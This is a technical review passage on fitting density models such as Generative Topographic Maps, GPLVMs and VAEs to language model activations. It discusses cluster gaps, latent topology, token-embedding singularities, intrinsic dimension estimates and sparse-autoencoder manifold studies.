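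$$c(u_i,u_j) = \left(\frac{2\,l_i\,l_j}{l_i^2+l_j^2}\right)^{L/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}{l_i^2+l_j^2}\right)$$

Here $l_i$ is the length-scale at node $i$, the distance over which the sheet stays roughly straight. Two nodes 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88 if both length-scales are 1, so they move almost together. If both length-scales are 0.2, the correlation is 0.04 and they move almost independently. The model learns the length-scales from the data and puts a separate smoothness prior on them, so stiffness changes gradually across the map.

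This could suit Haiku's character count, because its features cover wider ranges as the count grows, which suggests that the curve turns faster at the start of a line than at the end.

The method takes a lot of computation, though. Kusaba and colleagues fitted it to 39 properties of 54 chemical elements, using 10,000 rounds of random sampling and discarding the first 5,000. They had to start with 25 nodes and add more later because fitting many nodes from the start was slow and unstable. A data set of a million activations with 4,096 dimensions would need a much faster fitting method.

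### Gaps between clusters

If a data set consists of two separate clusters, a connected sheet that covers both must cross the empty space between them. For example, if a straight latent line with evenly spaced nodes runs through two clusters that are each 2 units long and 1 unit apart, a fifth of the nodes lie in the gap.

Those nodes add almost nothing to the density at any data point, but each still holds $1/K$ of the total probability. If a fraction $f$ of the nodes lies in the gap, sharing their probability among the other nodes would multiply the density at every data point by $1/(1-f)$. The cost of the gap, in log likelihood per data point, is therefore

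$$-\ln(1-f)$$

For $f = 0.2$ this is 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In Svensén's experiment with two clusters, the flexible sheet scored 0.27 nats per point higher than the stiff one on new data. Avoiding the gap may explain part of that gain, but the flexible sheet could also follow the shapes of the clusters more closely.

In a residual stream, the same penalty for leaving nodes in a gap is tiny compared with other contributions to the likelihood. In $D$ dimensions, reducing the noise variance by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ raises the log likelihood by about $D\varepsilon/2$ per point. To make up for leaving a fifth of its nodes in a gap, a sheet has to reduce the noise variance by 3.7% with the 12 pipeline measurements, but by only 0.011% with 4,096 dimensions. A good likelihood is therefore no evidence that the sheet avoids empty space.

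In this example, the model puts about a fifth of its probability in a gap that contains no data. This can still mislead a researcher who uses the model to check edited activations during steering, because an edit that landed in the gap would look normal. Such gaps are likely to be common, since the seven weekdays form distinct clusters once shared context is removed, and mixtures of factor analyzers also find clusters in activations.

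The simplest remedy is to let each node have its own weight. The M-step then sets the weight of node $k$ to $g_k/N$, its share of the total responsibility, and nodes in the gap fade out. Svensén suggests a smoother version, in which the weights depend on latent position through the basis functions:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\exp\!\left(v^{\mathsf T}\phi(x_k)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(v^{\mathsf T}\phi(x_j)\right)}$$

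The vector $v$ no longer has an exact formula, so each M-step needs a numerical search.

Free weights improve the density model but can make the map less useful as a visualization. Equal weights encourage the fit to use as much of the map as possible. Without them, Svensén thinks the two clusters might end up on opposite edges of the map, with nothing in between. The magnification factor would also become less informative, because the model could fit a dense region by giving a few nodes more weight instead of packing more nodes into it.

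### Loops and seams

A straight latent line can bend into a circle, but its two ends remain far apart on the map. If the line runs from Monday to Sunday around the weekday circle, an activation halfway between Sunday and Monday is equally close to both ends, so each end has a responsibility of about one half. The posterior mean then lies in the middle of the line, at Thursday, on the opposite side of the circle from the activation.

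The number of points this affects depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the circle's radius, about 6% of evenly spread points lie within two standard deviations of the seam. Comparing the posterior mean with the mode reveals many of these points, but the plot still shows neighbouring activations at opposite ends.

A ring-shaped latent space removes the seam. Svensén suggests letting $x$ run from 0 to $2\pi$ and using sines and cosines as basis functions. For ripples of up to three cycles, the map is

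$$y(x) = w_0 + \sum_{q=1}^{3}\left(w_q\cos qx + v_q\sin qx\right)$$

This has only seven basis functions, and the M-step is still a set of linear equations. It also solves the problem of tight bends, because a ripple of three cycles needs no larger weights than a single cycle of the same height. The posterior mean has to be calculated differently, because the ordinary average of 1° and 359° is 180° rather than 0°. Averaging the cosines and sines, weighted by responsibility, and taking the angle of the result fixes this.

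For two circular quantities, such as the weekday and the month, the latent space can be a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Multiplying the seven functions for one angle by the seven for the other gives 49 basis functions. If the two circles add together in the activations, a constant and six functions for each angle are enough, 13 in total. Comparing the two fits would test whether the concepts interact.

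A sphere is harder because a rectangular grid cannot cover it without a seam or crowding at the poles. But the nodes of a GTM don't have to form a rectangle. Kusaba and colleagues let them form a spiral, cylinder or cone in a three-dimensional latent space, and a sphere would work the same way. A spherical grid would suit the map of the night sky that Berdnikov and Liokumovich recovered from language models.

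Changing the latent space can help explain a break in the map, as it did for Kusaba and colleagues' periodic tables. On a square grid, most of their tables had a break between the noble gases (group 18) and the alkali metals (group 1), even though each noble gas directly precedes an alkali metal in atomic number. The edges of the square might have caused the break. On a cone, the elements formed a spiral in nearly the right order, but an empty strip still separated the two groups. Kusaba and colleagues think the strip reflects a real gap in chemical properties.

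Choosing a ring for data that do not form one also causes problems. If the data lie along half a circle and the ring closes with a straight line between the ends, 39% of evenly spaced nodes lie in empty space, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.49 nats per point. The ring could instead fold flat and cover the half-circle twice, but then every activation would have two equally good positions on the ring. Svensén recommends special latent spaces when the analyst already knows the shape of the data, but analysts exploring activations rarely do.

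### Several sheets

Another way to deal with gaps is to use several maps, each with its own sheet. Svensén's mixture of GTMs has the density

$$p(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\pi_j}{K_j}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j} p(t\mid x_{jk})$$

where $x_{jk}$ is node $k$ of map $j$ and $\pi_j$ is the weight of that map. In the E-step, all the nodes in all the maps compete for each data point. In the M-step, each map updates its own $W$ separately, and $\pi_j$ becomes the map's share of the total responsibility. No sheet has to cross the gap between clusters that belong to different maps. Svensén proposes this for the pipeline data and reports that Bishop and Tipping had already visualised those data successfully with a mixture of flat models.

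With thousands of dimensions, it is safer for all the maps to share one value of $\beta$, for the same reason that it is safer for nodes to share one.

A mixture also loses the overall layout. Seven maps could describe the seven weekday clusters well, but no single plot would show that the days form a circle. The analyst would have to recover the order from the positions of the maps in activation space.

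Tino and Nabney (2002) argue in *Hierarchical GTM* that one two-dimensional plot may not capture everything of interest in a complex data set. They extend an earlier system that used a hierarchy of flat projections, replacing each projection with a GTM. With activations, an overview map could separate broad groups, such as code and prose, and lower maps could show the variation within each group.

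*Hierarchical GTM* uses an example to show why the smaller maps should be able to curve. The data lie near a surface with four humps. Many flat sheets could cover it, but four gently curved ones describe it more naturally. Curved maps can bend too much, so the system displays each sheet's stretching and curvature to help the analyst control both.

*1-DREAM* points out that hierarchical GTMs and similar methods inherit the assumptions of the models they extend. The analyst still has to choose the number of latent dimensions in advance, and shapes with a complicated topology remain difficult.

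### Branches

Some connected shapes have branches. The artificial data set in *1-DREAM* imitates a jellyfish galaxy, with two curved streams of points trailing from a thick head. In a language model, the activations for a word with two meanings might start close together in the early layers and separate as context makes the meaning clear. If an analyst pooled the activations from all the layers, the cloud could look like a Y.

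A single line can cover all three arms of a Y shape only by running out along one arm and back, so every point on that arm has two positions on the map. A mixture of two lines could cover the shape, but the model would not specify where they join.

A graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, can branch where the data do. Svensén describes a model by Utsugi that comes close to this. It drops the basis functions and lets each centre move by itself, but penalises bending between neighbouring centres. Utsugi also showed how to allow cuts or tears in the sheet. The same idea works on any graph. If the penalty is $\alpha/\beta$ times the sum of the squared lengths of all the links, the M-step becomes

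$$\left(G + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\mathcal{G}\right) Y = R\,T$$

where each row of $Y$ is a centre. The matrix $\mathcal{G}$ has the number of links at each node on its diagonal, $-1$ for each linked pair and zeros elsewhere. A graph can have loops, branches or separate pieces, and the equations remain linear.

There are three drawbacks. Fitting the model means solving equations for all $K$ nodes instead of for the smaller number of basis functions. The model has no continuous sheet, so it defines no positions between nodes and no smooth magnification factor. Someone also has to choose the links. An algorithm could link nodes that often share responsibility for the same data points, but the resulting graph may be too tangled to draw on a page.

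### Points where no sheet is smooth

A smooth sheet looks flat up close at every point. Some shapes have singular points where this isn't true, such as the tip of a cone or the pinch between two sausages in a chain. A smooth sheet can only approximate these points by bending very sharply.

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) searched for singular points in the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Input embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Their null hypothesis was that each token's neighbourhood is part of a smooth manifold without very sharp curvature.

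The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a manifold with $d$ dimensions, this count grows in proportion to $r^d$, so

$$\ln n(r) \approx d\,\ln r + \text{constant}$$

and a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes at some distance, and the change is significant at the 0.001 level, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token.

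The slope can change even when the points form a simple shape. For example, points spread over a long, narrow strip have a slope of 2 at distances shorter than the strip's width and 1 at longer distances. To allow for this, the researchers also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens form a fiber bundle. In a fiber bundle, every point of a large-scale shape has the same kind of small-scale variation around it. The slope can then fall as the distance grows but never rise, so the test rejects this hypothesis when the slope rises significantly.

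| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle, shorter distances | Reject fiber bundle, longer distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker hypothesis is closer to what a GTM assumes. Robinson and colleagues point out that a fiber bundle can arise from a smooth signal plus noise with the same number of dimensions everywhere, which also describes a GTM's sheet and its isotropic noise. Only 23 tokens across the four models contradict this hypothesis.

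The manifold rejections amount to roughly one token in a thousand, which is close to what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance if the p-values were not corrected for the number of tokens. The paper describes its p-values as accounting for multiple testing. Even if they do not, the smallest p-value for each model multiplied by the vocabulary size is below 0.01. This is good evidence that each model has at least one irregular token, but the total counts depend heavily on the correction.

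A rejection does not prove that a point is singular, because a smooth manifold with very sharp bends can also fail the test. The researchers had to estimate in advance how sharply the manifold could bend, which they did by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. For a GTM, the distinction matters little, because a stiff sheet cannot follow either a singularity or a very sharp bend. The researchers also found that the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens, whereas a GTM's sheet has the same dimension everywhere. At shorter distances in GPT-2, the lower quartile was 20 and the upper quartile was 531.

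Some of the irregular tokens are words with more than one role, such as "affect" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral, which can be nouns or verbs. Others are fragments such as "aunder", which becomes "launder" with one more letter. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause singular points, but they also consider the training process a possible cause.

### Whether context smooths them out

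These tests concern static embeddings, but an analyst would normally fit a GTM to activations from later layers, where the surrounding text has changed each vector. Context might separate the meanings of "monitor" and remove the irregularity, though Robinson and colleagues argue that it cannot do so reliably.

The argument treats a text of $w$ tokens as a point in $T^w$, the product of $w$ copies of the token space $T$. For smooth shapes, if $X$ and the product $X \times Y$ are both manifolds, then $Y$ must be one too. If $T$ is not a manifold but $T^{w-1}$ is, then $T^w$ cannot be a manifold, because otherwise $T$ would have to be one. The singular points can therefore disappear for at most every other text length.

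This applies to lists of separate embeddings, not to activations. To connect the two, the researchers prove that a typical transformer carries the structure of $T^w$ into its output if two conditions hold:

$$m > \frac{2wd}{D} \quad\text{and}\quad w \ge m$$

Here $m$ is the number of output tokens under consideration and $d$ is the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains all the token embeddings. For Mistral, the researchers use $w = 4{,}096$, $D = 4{,}096$ and the median estimate of $d$ at shorter distances, which is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. The conditions fail for GPT-2 and Llemma with the equivalent estimates, but they hold for all four models with the lower estimates from longer distances.

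A GTM, however, treats activations one at a time. If a single activation counts as one output, then $m = 1$, and with the same estimate for Mistral the first condition holds only for texts of up to 42 tokens. For longer texts, the theorem does not guarantee that a single activation preserves the singular points. It could still preserve them, but only measurements of the activations can show whether it does.

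The available measurements suggest that activations form smoother shapes after the first layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found very little local curvature in six small models, and its two estimates of dimension disagreed strongly only at layer 0, the input embeddings. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the study had only about 1,800 activations per layer. With so few points, a neighbourhood can cover a large region, and the measurements could miss a small cusp inside it.

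A GTM also does not need perfect smoothness, because its noise blurs any feature much smaller than $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. A cusp of that size would hardly affect the fit. Irregular tokens matter more if they are common in the data or if their activations extend far from the sheet. An analyst could check for this by comparing tokens by their average distance from the sheet, then refitting the map without those that lie unusually far away.

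## How many latent dimensions would the map need?

One or two latent dimensions can be enough to map a single concept across carefully chosen prompts. A broad sample of text probably needs many more, but the usual methods for estimating the number are unreliable.

### Counting dimensions from neighbours

A common estimator is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". It uses only the distances from each data point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. If the data spread evenly over a small region with $d$ dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within distance $r_2$. The share of that space within a smaller distance $r$ is $(r/r_2)^d$, so the ratio of the two distances follows a simple law:

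$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. When there are many dimensions, most of the space lies near the outer edge, so both neighbours are almost equally far away. The logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\left(r_{n,2}/r_{n,1}\right)}$$

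for $N$ data points. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* applied this formula to every layer of six small models, along with a maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) that uses more neighbours.

| Model | Dimensions of the stream | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
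| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the estimates rise to a peak in the middle layers and then fall. The TwoNN peaks are very similar, even though the largest streams have almost three times as many dimensions as the smallest. With about 1,800 activations per layer, the random error is only about 2%, so any serious error must come from the method's assumptions.

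### What the estimates may measure

One assumption is that the two neighbours are close by. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension and found that both estimators underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. This may be because neighbours are farther apart in higher dimensions. With $N$ points in a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about $N^{-1/d}$ away. With 5,000 points, this distance is 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.84 in 50. For 1,800 activations in 20 dimensions, it is 0.69, more than two-thirds of the way to the ball's surface.

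A consistent underestimate could still show which layers have more dimensions than others. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates fail even at this. Their proof defines the dimension at a point through the probability $P(r)$ of finding data within a distance $r$:

$$d = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(r)}{\ln r}$$

Suppose a layer never stretches distances by more than a factor of $L$. Then every data point within $r/L$ of a given point ends up within $r$ of that point's image. The probability within $r$ of the image is therefore at least $P(r/L)$, so the dimension can't increase. Most neural network components limit stretching in this way, and standard attention does so as long as its inputs stay within a bounded region. Yet the estimates rose through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, as they did in image-recognition networks.

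The contradiction is clearer for image networks than for language models. For the language models, Schulte and Rügamer used only each prompt's last-token activation, and attention adds information from earlier tokens to it. The proof limits the dimension of the activations at all positions taken together, so the dimension at one position could rise without contradicting the proof.

Their other theoretical result is specific to language models. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible prompts, and each produces one activation at a given position and layer. A countable set of points has dimension zero, so any positive estimate depends on the scale of measurement. A map can still be useful, because a dotted line also has dimension zero but looks like a line from far enough away.

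Schulte and Rügamer then investigated what drives the estimates. The number of coordinates is the same in every layer of these models, so it can't explain the rise. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changes across layers, but the vectors become longer, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances of 1.0 and 1.1 both move away by 1, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.10 to 1.05. The dimension this ratio implies (one divided by its logarithm) rises from about 10 to 20, although nothing suggests that the data have gained any coordinates.

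The estimates also rise and fall with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$. If $m$ components split the variance equally, $e^S = m$, so $e^S$ is an effective number of directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates reflect how the variance is spread across components. Their evidence is that the two quantities follow similar curves across layers, which doesn't prove that they measure the same thing.

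A curve can occupy many directions but need only one latent coordinate in a GTM. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, when associations fade slowly, a closed loop of many words has ripples whose size is inversely proportional to their frequency. For that loop, $e^S$ is about 10, but a GTM could follow it with one latent dimension.

Noise can also inflate the estimates. Suppose activations in 2,048 dimensions scatter around a two-dimensional sheet with a variance of 1 in every direction, as a GTM assumes. The noise adds about $2 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096$ to the squared distance between any two points. If two neighbours of a point are at distances of 10 and 14 along the sheet, the ratio is 1.4, which is typical of two dimensions. With the noise, the distances become about 64.8 and 65.5, and the ratio falls to 1.011, which is typical of about 61 dimensions.

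Having too few data points lowers the estimate and noise raises it, so the true number of latent dimensions could be higher or lower than about 20.

### The cost of a grid

Suppose an analyst nevertheless took the estimates at face value and built a 20-dimensional GTM. At 20 nodes per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 400 nodes, and a 20-dimensional grid has

$$20^{20} \approx 10^{26}$$

With a sample of a billion activations, the map would have about $10^{17}$ nodes for every data point. Even a grid with three nodes per axis, the fewest that can show a bend, has 3.5 billion nodes.

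Placing the nodes at random doesn't solve the problem. If each data point's latent position can be determined, despite the noise, to within a tenth of the range on each of 20 axes, only one random node in $10^{20}$ falls in the right region. The model would need about that many nodes to have one near each data point.

A grid also has a node for every combination of coordinates. That would be necessary if the 20 coordinates interacted freely, but if they belong to separate concepts that add together, the grid describes the same few shapes repeatedly.

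### Sums of separate shapes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives this idea a formal definition, the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Each concept $i$ has its own manifold, and $f_i$ maps a position $m_i$ on that manifold to a point in the activation space. The set $S$ contains the few concepts present in a particular activation. If every manifold is a ray, the definition reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers use the definition as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

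The dimensions of the active manifolds usually add up, so 20 active concepts that each vary along a curve need 20 latent coordinates. The set $S$ also changes from token to token. With 48 concepts and four active at a time, there are 194,580 possible sets, and a mixture of GTMs might need a separate map for each.

The smallest interesting case has two circles, such as one for the weekday and one for the month. If they lie in perpendicular planes, an activation is

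$$h = (r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta,\; s\cos\varphi,\; s\sin\varphi)$$

with zeros in all the other dimensions. The angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$ vary independently, so the activations cover a torus.

If a one-dimensional GTM follows the weekday circle, it has to treat the month circle as noise. This noise is far from isotropic, with a variance of $s^2/2$ in each of two dimensions and none in the others, but the fitted model spreads it evenly over all $D$ dimensions. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, the model assigns the month plane 1/1,024 of its actual variance.

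The noise isn't Gaussian either. Every activation is at a distance $s$ from the centre of the month circle, where a Gaussian would have its highest density. Along any line in the month plane, the scatter has an excess kurtosis of $-1.5$, whereas sparse concepts have large positive excess kurtosis. A noise model with heavier tails, which helps with sparse concepts, would therefore fit the circle worse.

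The weekday map can still be right. Because the planes are perpendicular, the month changes an activation's squared distance from every node by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the responsibilities. If the planes overlapped, the month would shift activations along the weekday circle. The model badly underestimates this scatter, so it would assign the shifted activations to the wrong day with great confidence.

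### A string wound around a doughnut

A more flexible GTM may wind around both circles instead of following the weekday circle. Suppose both circles have a radius of 1 and the fitted curve goes around the month circle five times for each turn of the weekday circle, like string wound around a doughnut. The average squared distance from the data to the curve then falls from 1 to about 0.13. In four dimensions, this raises the log likelihood by about 1.4 nats per data point, even after accounting for the curve's greater length.

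The density improves, but the map becomes harder to read. Each month now appears at five places on the latent line, once for each winding. Activations on neighbouring windings may be close in the residual stream but far apart on the map.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* includes a lemma about dictionaries made of points rather than directions. The same reasoning applies to the centres of a GTM and explains why the nodes can't do better. If two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and every point of the second is at least $\delta$ from the origin, then any centre within $\varepsilon$ of the combined shape is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ from the first manifold. For two circles of radius 1, a centre close to the data is therefore almost a full radius from the weekday circle, so it represents a combination such as a Tuesday in March rather than Tuesday in general.

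A two-dimensional GTM with a torus as its latent space can represent every combination of angles on two circles. With ten circles that add together, the map $y(x)$ needs only 61 basis functions (a constant and six for each circle). But with 20 grid points per circle, the grid needs $20^{10}$ nodes, about 10 trillion, because the E-step compares each data point with every combination of angles.

There is a shortcut if all ten planes are perpendicular. The squared distance then splits into a separate part for each circle, and the responsibilities become a product:

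$$R(x_1,\dots,x_{10}) = R_1(x_1)\,R_2(x_2)\cdots R_{10}(x_{10})$$

Ten rings of 20 nodes each replace the 10 trillion combinations, so the analyst fits ten one-dimensional GTMs, each in its own plane. Superposition makes this inexact, because the planes can't all be perpendicular if together they have more dimensions than the residual stream. The analyst also has to know the planes beforehand, and SAEs might be a way to find them.

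### How SAEs represent a curve

An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of directions, so in principle it can assign some directions to the weekday and others to the month. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines an SAE as capturing a manifold when a small, fixed group of directions can reconstruct every point on it. For example, two directions span the plane of a circle.

The alternative is tiling, where different directions cover different parts of the manifold. In its extreme form, shattering, only one or a few directions are active at each point, and the active ones change along the curve. In dilution, which is less orderly, many directions overlap, several are active at each point, and no small group covers the whole shape.

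The researchers proved that an SAE with a low reconstruction error captures a manifold spanning $k$ dimensions if its dictionary meets two conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the same subspace as the manifold, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the coefficients, but trained SAEs use a simpler one.

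To see what trained SAEs do, the researchers built a benchmark from circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 directions on 2 million data points, allowing 3 to 25 active directions per point.

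The SAE captured shapes best when about four directions could be active. When fewer could be active, unrelated shapes shared directions. When many more could be active, the SAE diluted each shape by spreading it across redundant directions. The benchmark may be easier than a real residual stream because its 48 shapes span only 126 dimensions in total. They would just fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, although their random orientations make them overlap.

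The results for a language model were worse. The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. None represented the known curves with a compact group of directions. Reconstruction kept improving as directions were added well beyond the number of dimensions a curve spans, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

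Despite this, the shapes were more stable than the features. Different SAEs learned directions that matched only weakly, but when the researchers compared only activations on a particular curve, the features' responses aligned strongly across SAEs. This is encouraging for a GTM, which models the curve as a whole and doesn't depend on any one way of dividing it.

The researchers also used steering to test whether the shapes affect the model's behaviour. For temperature, they sorted the prompts into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved an activation in small steps along a straight line from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly along the way. Steering between Wednesday and Thursday produced a similar gradual change.

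This shows that the subspace influences the output. It is weaker evidence that the points in between mean anything, because a network's output changes continuously even along a line between two unrelated clusters. Gupta and colleagues found seven steps around the weekday ring, which is a reason for caution.

### Grouping features without labels

If an SAE divides a curve among many features, an analyst has to work out which features belong together. Similarity in direction is a poor guide because features for opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions, and the directions that span a captured shape may be perpendicular.

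*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* groups features by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability:

$$\ln p(s) = \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \ln Z$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the numbers $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other features. Raw correlations don't take the other features into account, so two features can correlate just because both depend on a third.

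The couplings also indicate how the SAE represents a shape. Captured shapes have mostly positive couplings, shattered shapes have mostly negative ones, and diluted shapes have a mixture. The grouping algorithm therefore looks for strong couplings of either sign.

On the benchmark, the groups matched the true shapes. For Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The three concepts separated most clearly under Ising couplings and under the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Ordinary correlation and cosine similarity between directions both failed to separate them. Nine features make a small test, but the full method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It found a previously unknown shape too, related to measurement error and imprecision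 in scientific text.

The researchers call this approach "a workaround, not a solution" because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

### Fitting in a smaller space

The most useful output of this method for a GTM is the subspace that a group of features spans. An analyst could project the activations onto that subspace and fit a one- or two-dimensional map there. This projection reproduced the continuous shape most faithfully of the several ways the researchers compared for viewing a group of features.

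The projection could also solve the problem of small curves, which are hard to find among all the other variation. Suppose a curve lies in three dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream and accounts for 1% of the variance, with the rest spread evenly across all dimensions. Those three dimensions contain only about 3/4,096 of the rest, so the curve accounts for about 93% of the variance within them. The variance in real activations isn't spread evenly, so the curve's share could be much lower. But the projection removes most of the competing variation without requiring a label for each token.

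Another option is to use prompts that hold the other concepts fixed. In one template from the study, "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", only the number changes. If concepts add together, the fixed ones contribute the same vector to every activation. The GTM's constant basis function would account for that vector, and one latent dimension would be enough for the temperature.

The templates produced 150 prompts for temperature, 99 for age and 420 for the day of the week combined with the time. These samples are small for a space of 4,096 dimensions, but a one-dimensional map needs only a few basis functions. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the concept in advance. The curve may also look different in ordinary text, where other concepts vary and may interact with the chosen one.

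### More dimensions without more nodes

The semi-linear models of Bishop and colleagues allow more latent dimensions without a larger grid. The sheet still curves along one or two latent coordinates, $x$, and the data can also vary in straight lines along $q$ others, $z$:

$$y(x,z) = W\phi(x) + Vz$$

If $z$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, averaging over it gives each node $k$ the density

$$p(t\mid x_k) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(t \mid W\phi(x_k),\; VV^{\mathsf T} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}I\right)$$

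In a semi-linear GTM, the columns of $V$ give the noise a different width in each of $q$ directions, and increasing $q$ doesn't add nodes. The model could therefore fix most of the overconfidence that arises when a hundred directions are much noisier than the rest.

In the example with two circles, $V$ can cover the month plane. The model then has the right variance in that plane, but it describes the month circle as a filled disc. This is good enough if the analyst wants only a map of the weekdays, though the density is too high in the middle of the circle.

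$V$ might also cover the weekday plane, leaving the sheet with nothing to describe. This should give a lower likelihood if the circle is distinct. When the noise is a tenth of the radius, a ring fits the data in that plane better than a Gaussian disc by about 1.2 nats per data point. The advantage shrinks as the noise approaches the radius. An analyst should also try several starting points and values of $q$.

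A Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) removes the grid altogether. Each data point has its own latent position, which the fit adjusts directly, so 20 latent dimensions require only 20 numbers per data point. In place of a fixed set of basis functions, a Gaussian process describes the map. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Mixture Modeling with Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, explain that the usual method chooses the positions that maximise

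$$-\frac{D}{2}\ln\lvert K\rvert - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(K^{-1}TT^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

where each row of $T$ is a data point and $K_{ij}$ is the covariance between the map's values at the latent positions of points $i$ and $j$. The left-hand term favours smooth maps and the right-hand term favours maps that fit the data. Writing $K$ as a sum with one term per latent coordinate would make the concepts add together.

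One drawback of this flexibility is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. For a million activations, $K$ would have a trillion entries, so the analyst would need a much smaller sample or an approximation.

The other is that a GPLVM fitted in the usual way is a poor density model. Its objective rewards predicting the data from the latent positions and doesn't directly control where the density goes. Nickisch and Rasmussen confirmed this on nine data sets with between 6 and 256 dimensions. To fix it, they placed a small Gaussian around each latent position, mapped all of these into the data space and scored each data point using only the other points' Gaussians. Training could still inflate this score by pairing up latent positions, so that each point's Gaussian gave high density to its partner. They therefore left out several points at a time.

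The new method gave better densities, but it didn't always outperform simple alternatives. On images of handwritten digits, with 150 training examples, it scored 207 nats per test image, compared with 185 for the best ordinary Gaussian mixture. On three other data sets, it did worse than an ordinary mixture. The version with Gaussians around the latent positions also took 343 times as long to train as a standard GPLVM.

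Nickisch and Rasmussen complain that earlier work on such models, including the original GTM paper, did not compare them with very simple models. The same complaint would apply to a GTM of activations if an analyst judged it only by its picture.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) scales better to large data sets. One neural network, the decoder, replaces $W\phi(x)$, and another, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(x\mid t)$ over latent positions for each data point. Training raises a lower bound on the log likelihood:

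$$\ln p(t) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid t)}\!\left[\ln p(t\mid x)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(x\mid t)\,\Vert\,p(x)\right)$$

The first term on the right-hand side of the inequality rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL divergence penalises proposals that differ from the prior $p(x)$. A VAE does not need to sum over a grid, so it can have 20 latent dimensions and train on millions of activations.

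In exchange, the analyst loses the exact likelihood and the simple linear equations of the M-step. The coordinates also become harder to interpret. With the usual Gaussian prior, rotating the latent space and adjusting the decoder to match gives the same density, so a single coordinate need not correspond to a concept. No one can view 20 coordinates at once, and plotting every pair would take 190 charts.

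## What have density models fitted to language model activations found?

Searches of preprint archives and the web in early December 2026 found no GTM fitted to transformer activations. *TopoAct* (2019) came closest to a map, covering 81,857 tokens at each of the 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer. Its graphs link clusters that have activations in common. They help with exploration, but they have no noise model and give no probability for an activation.

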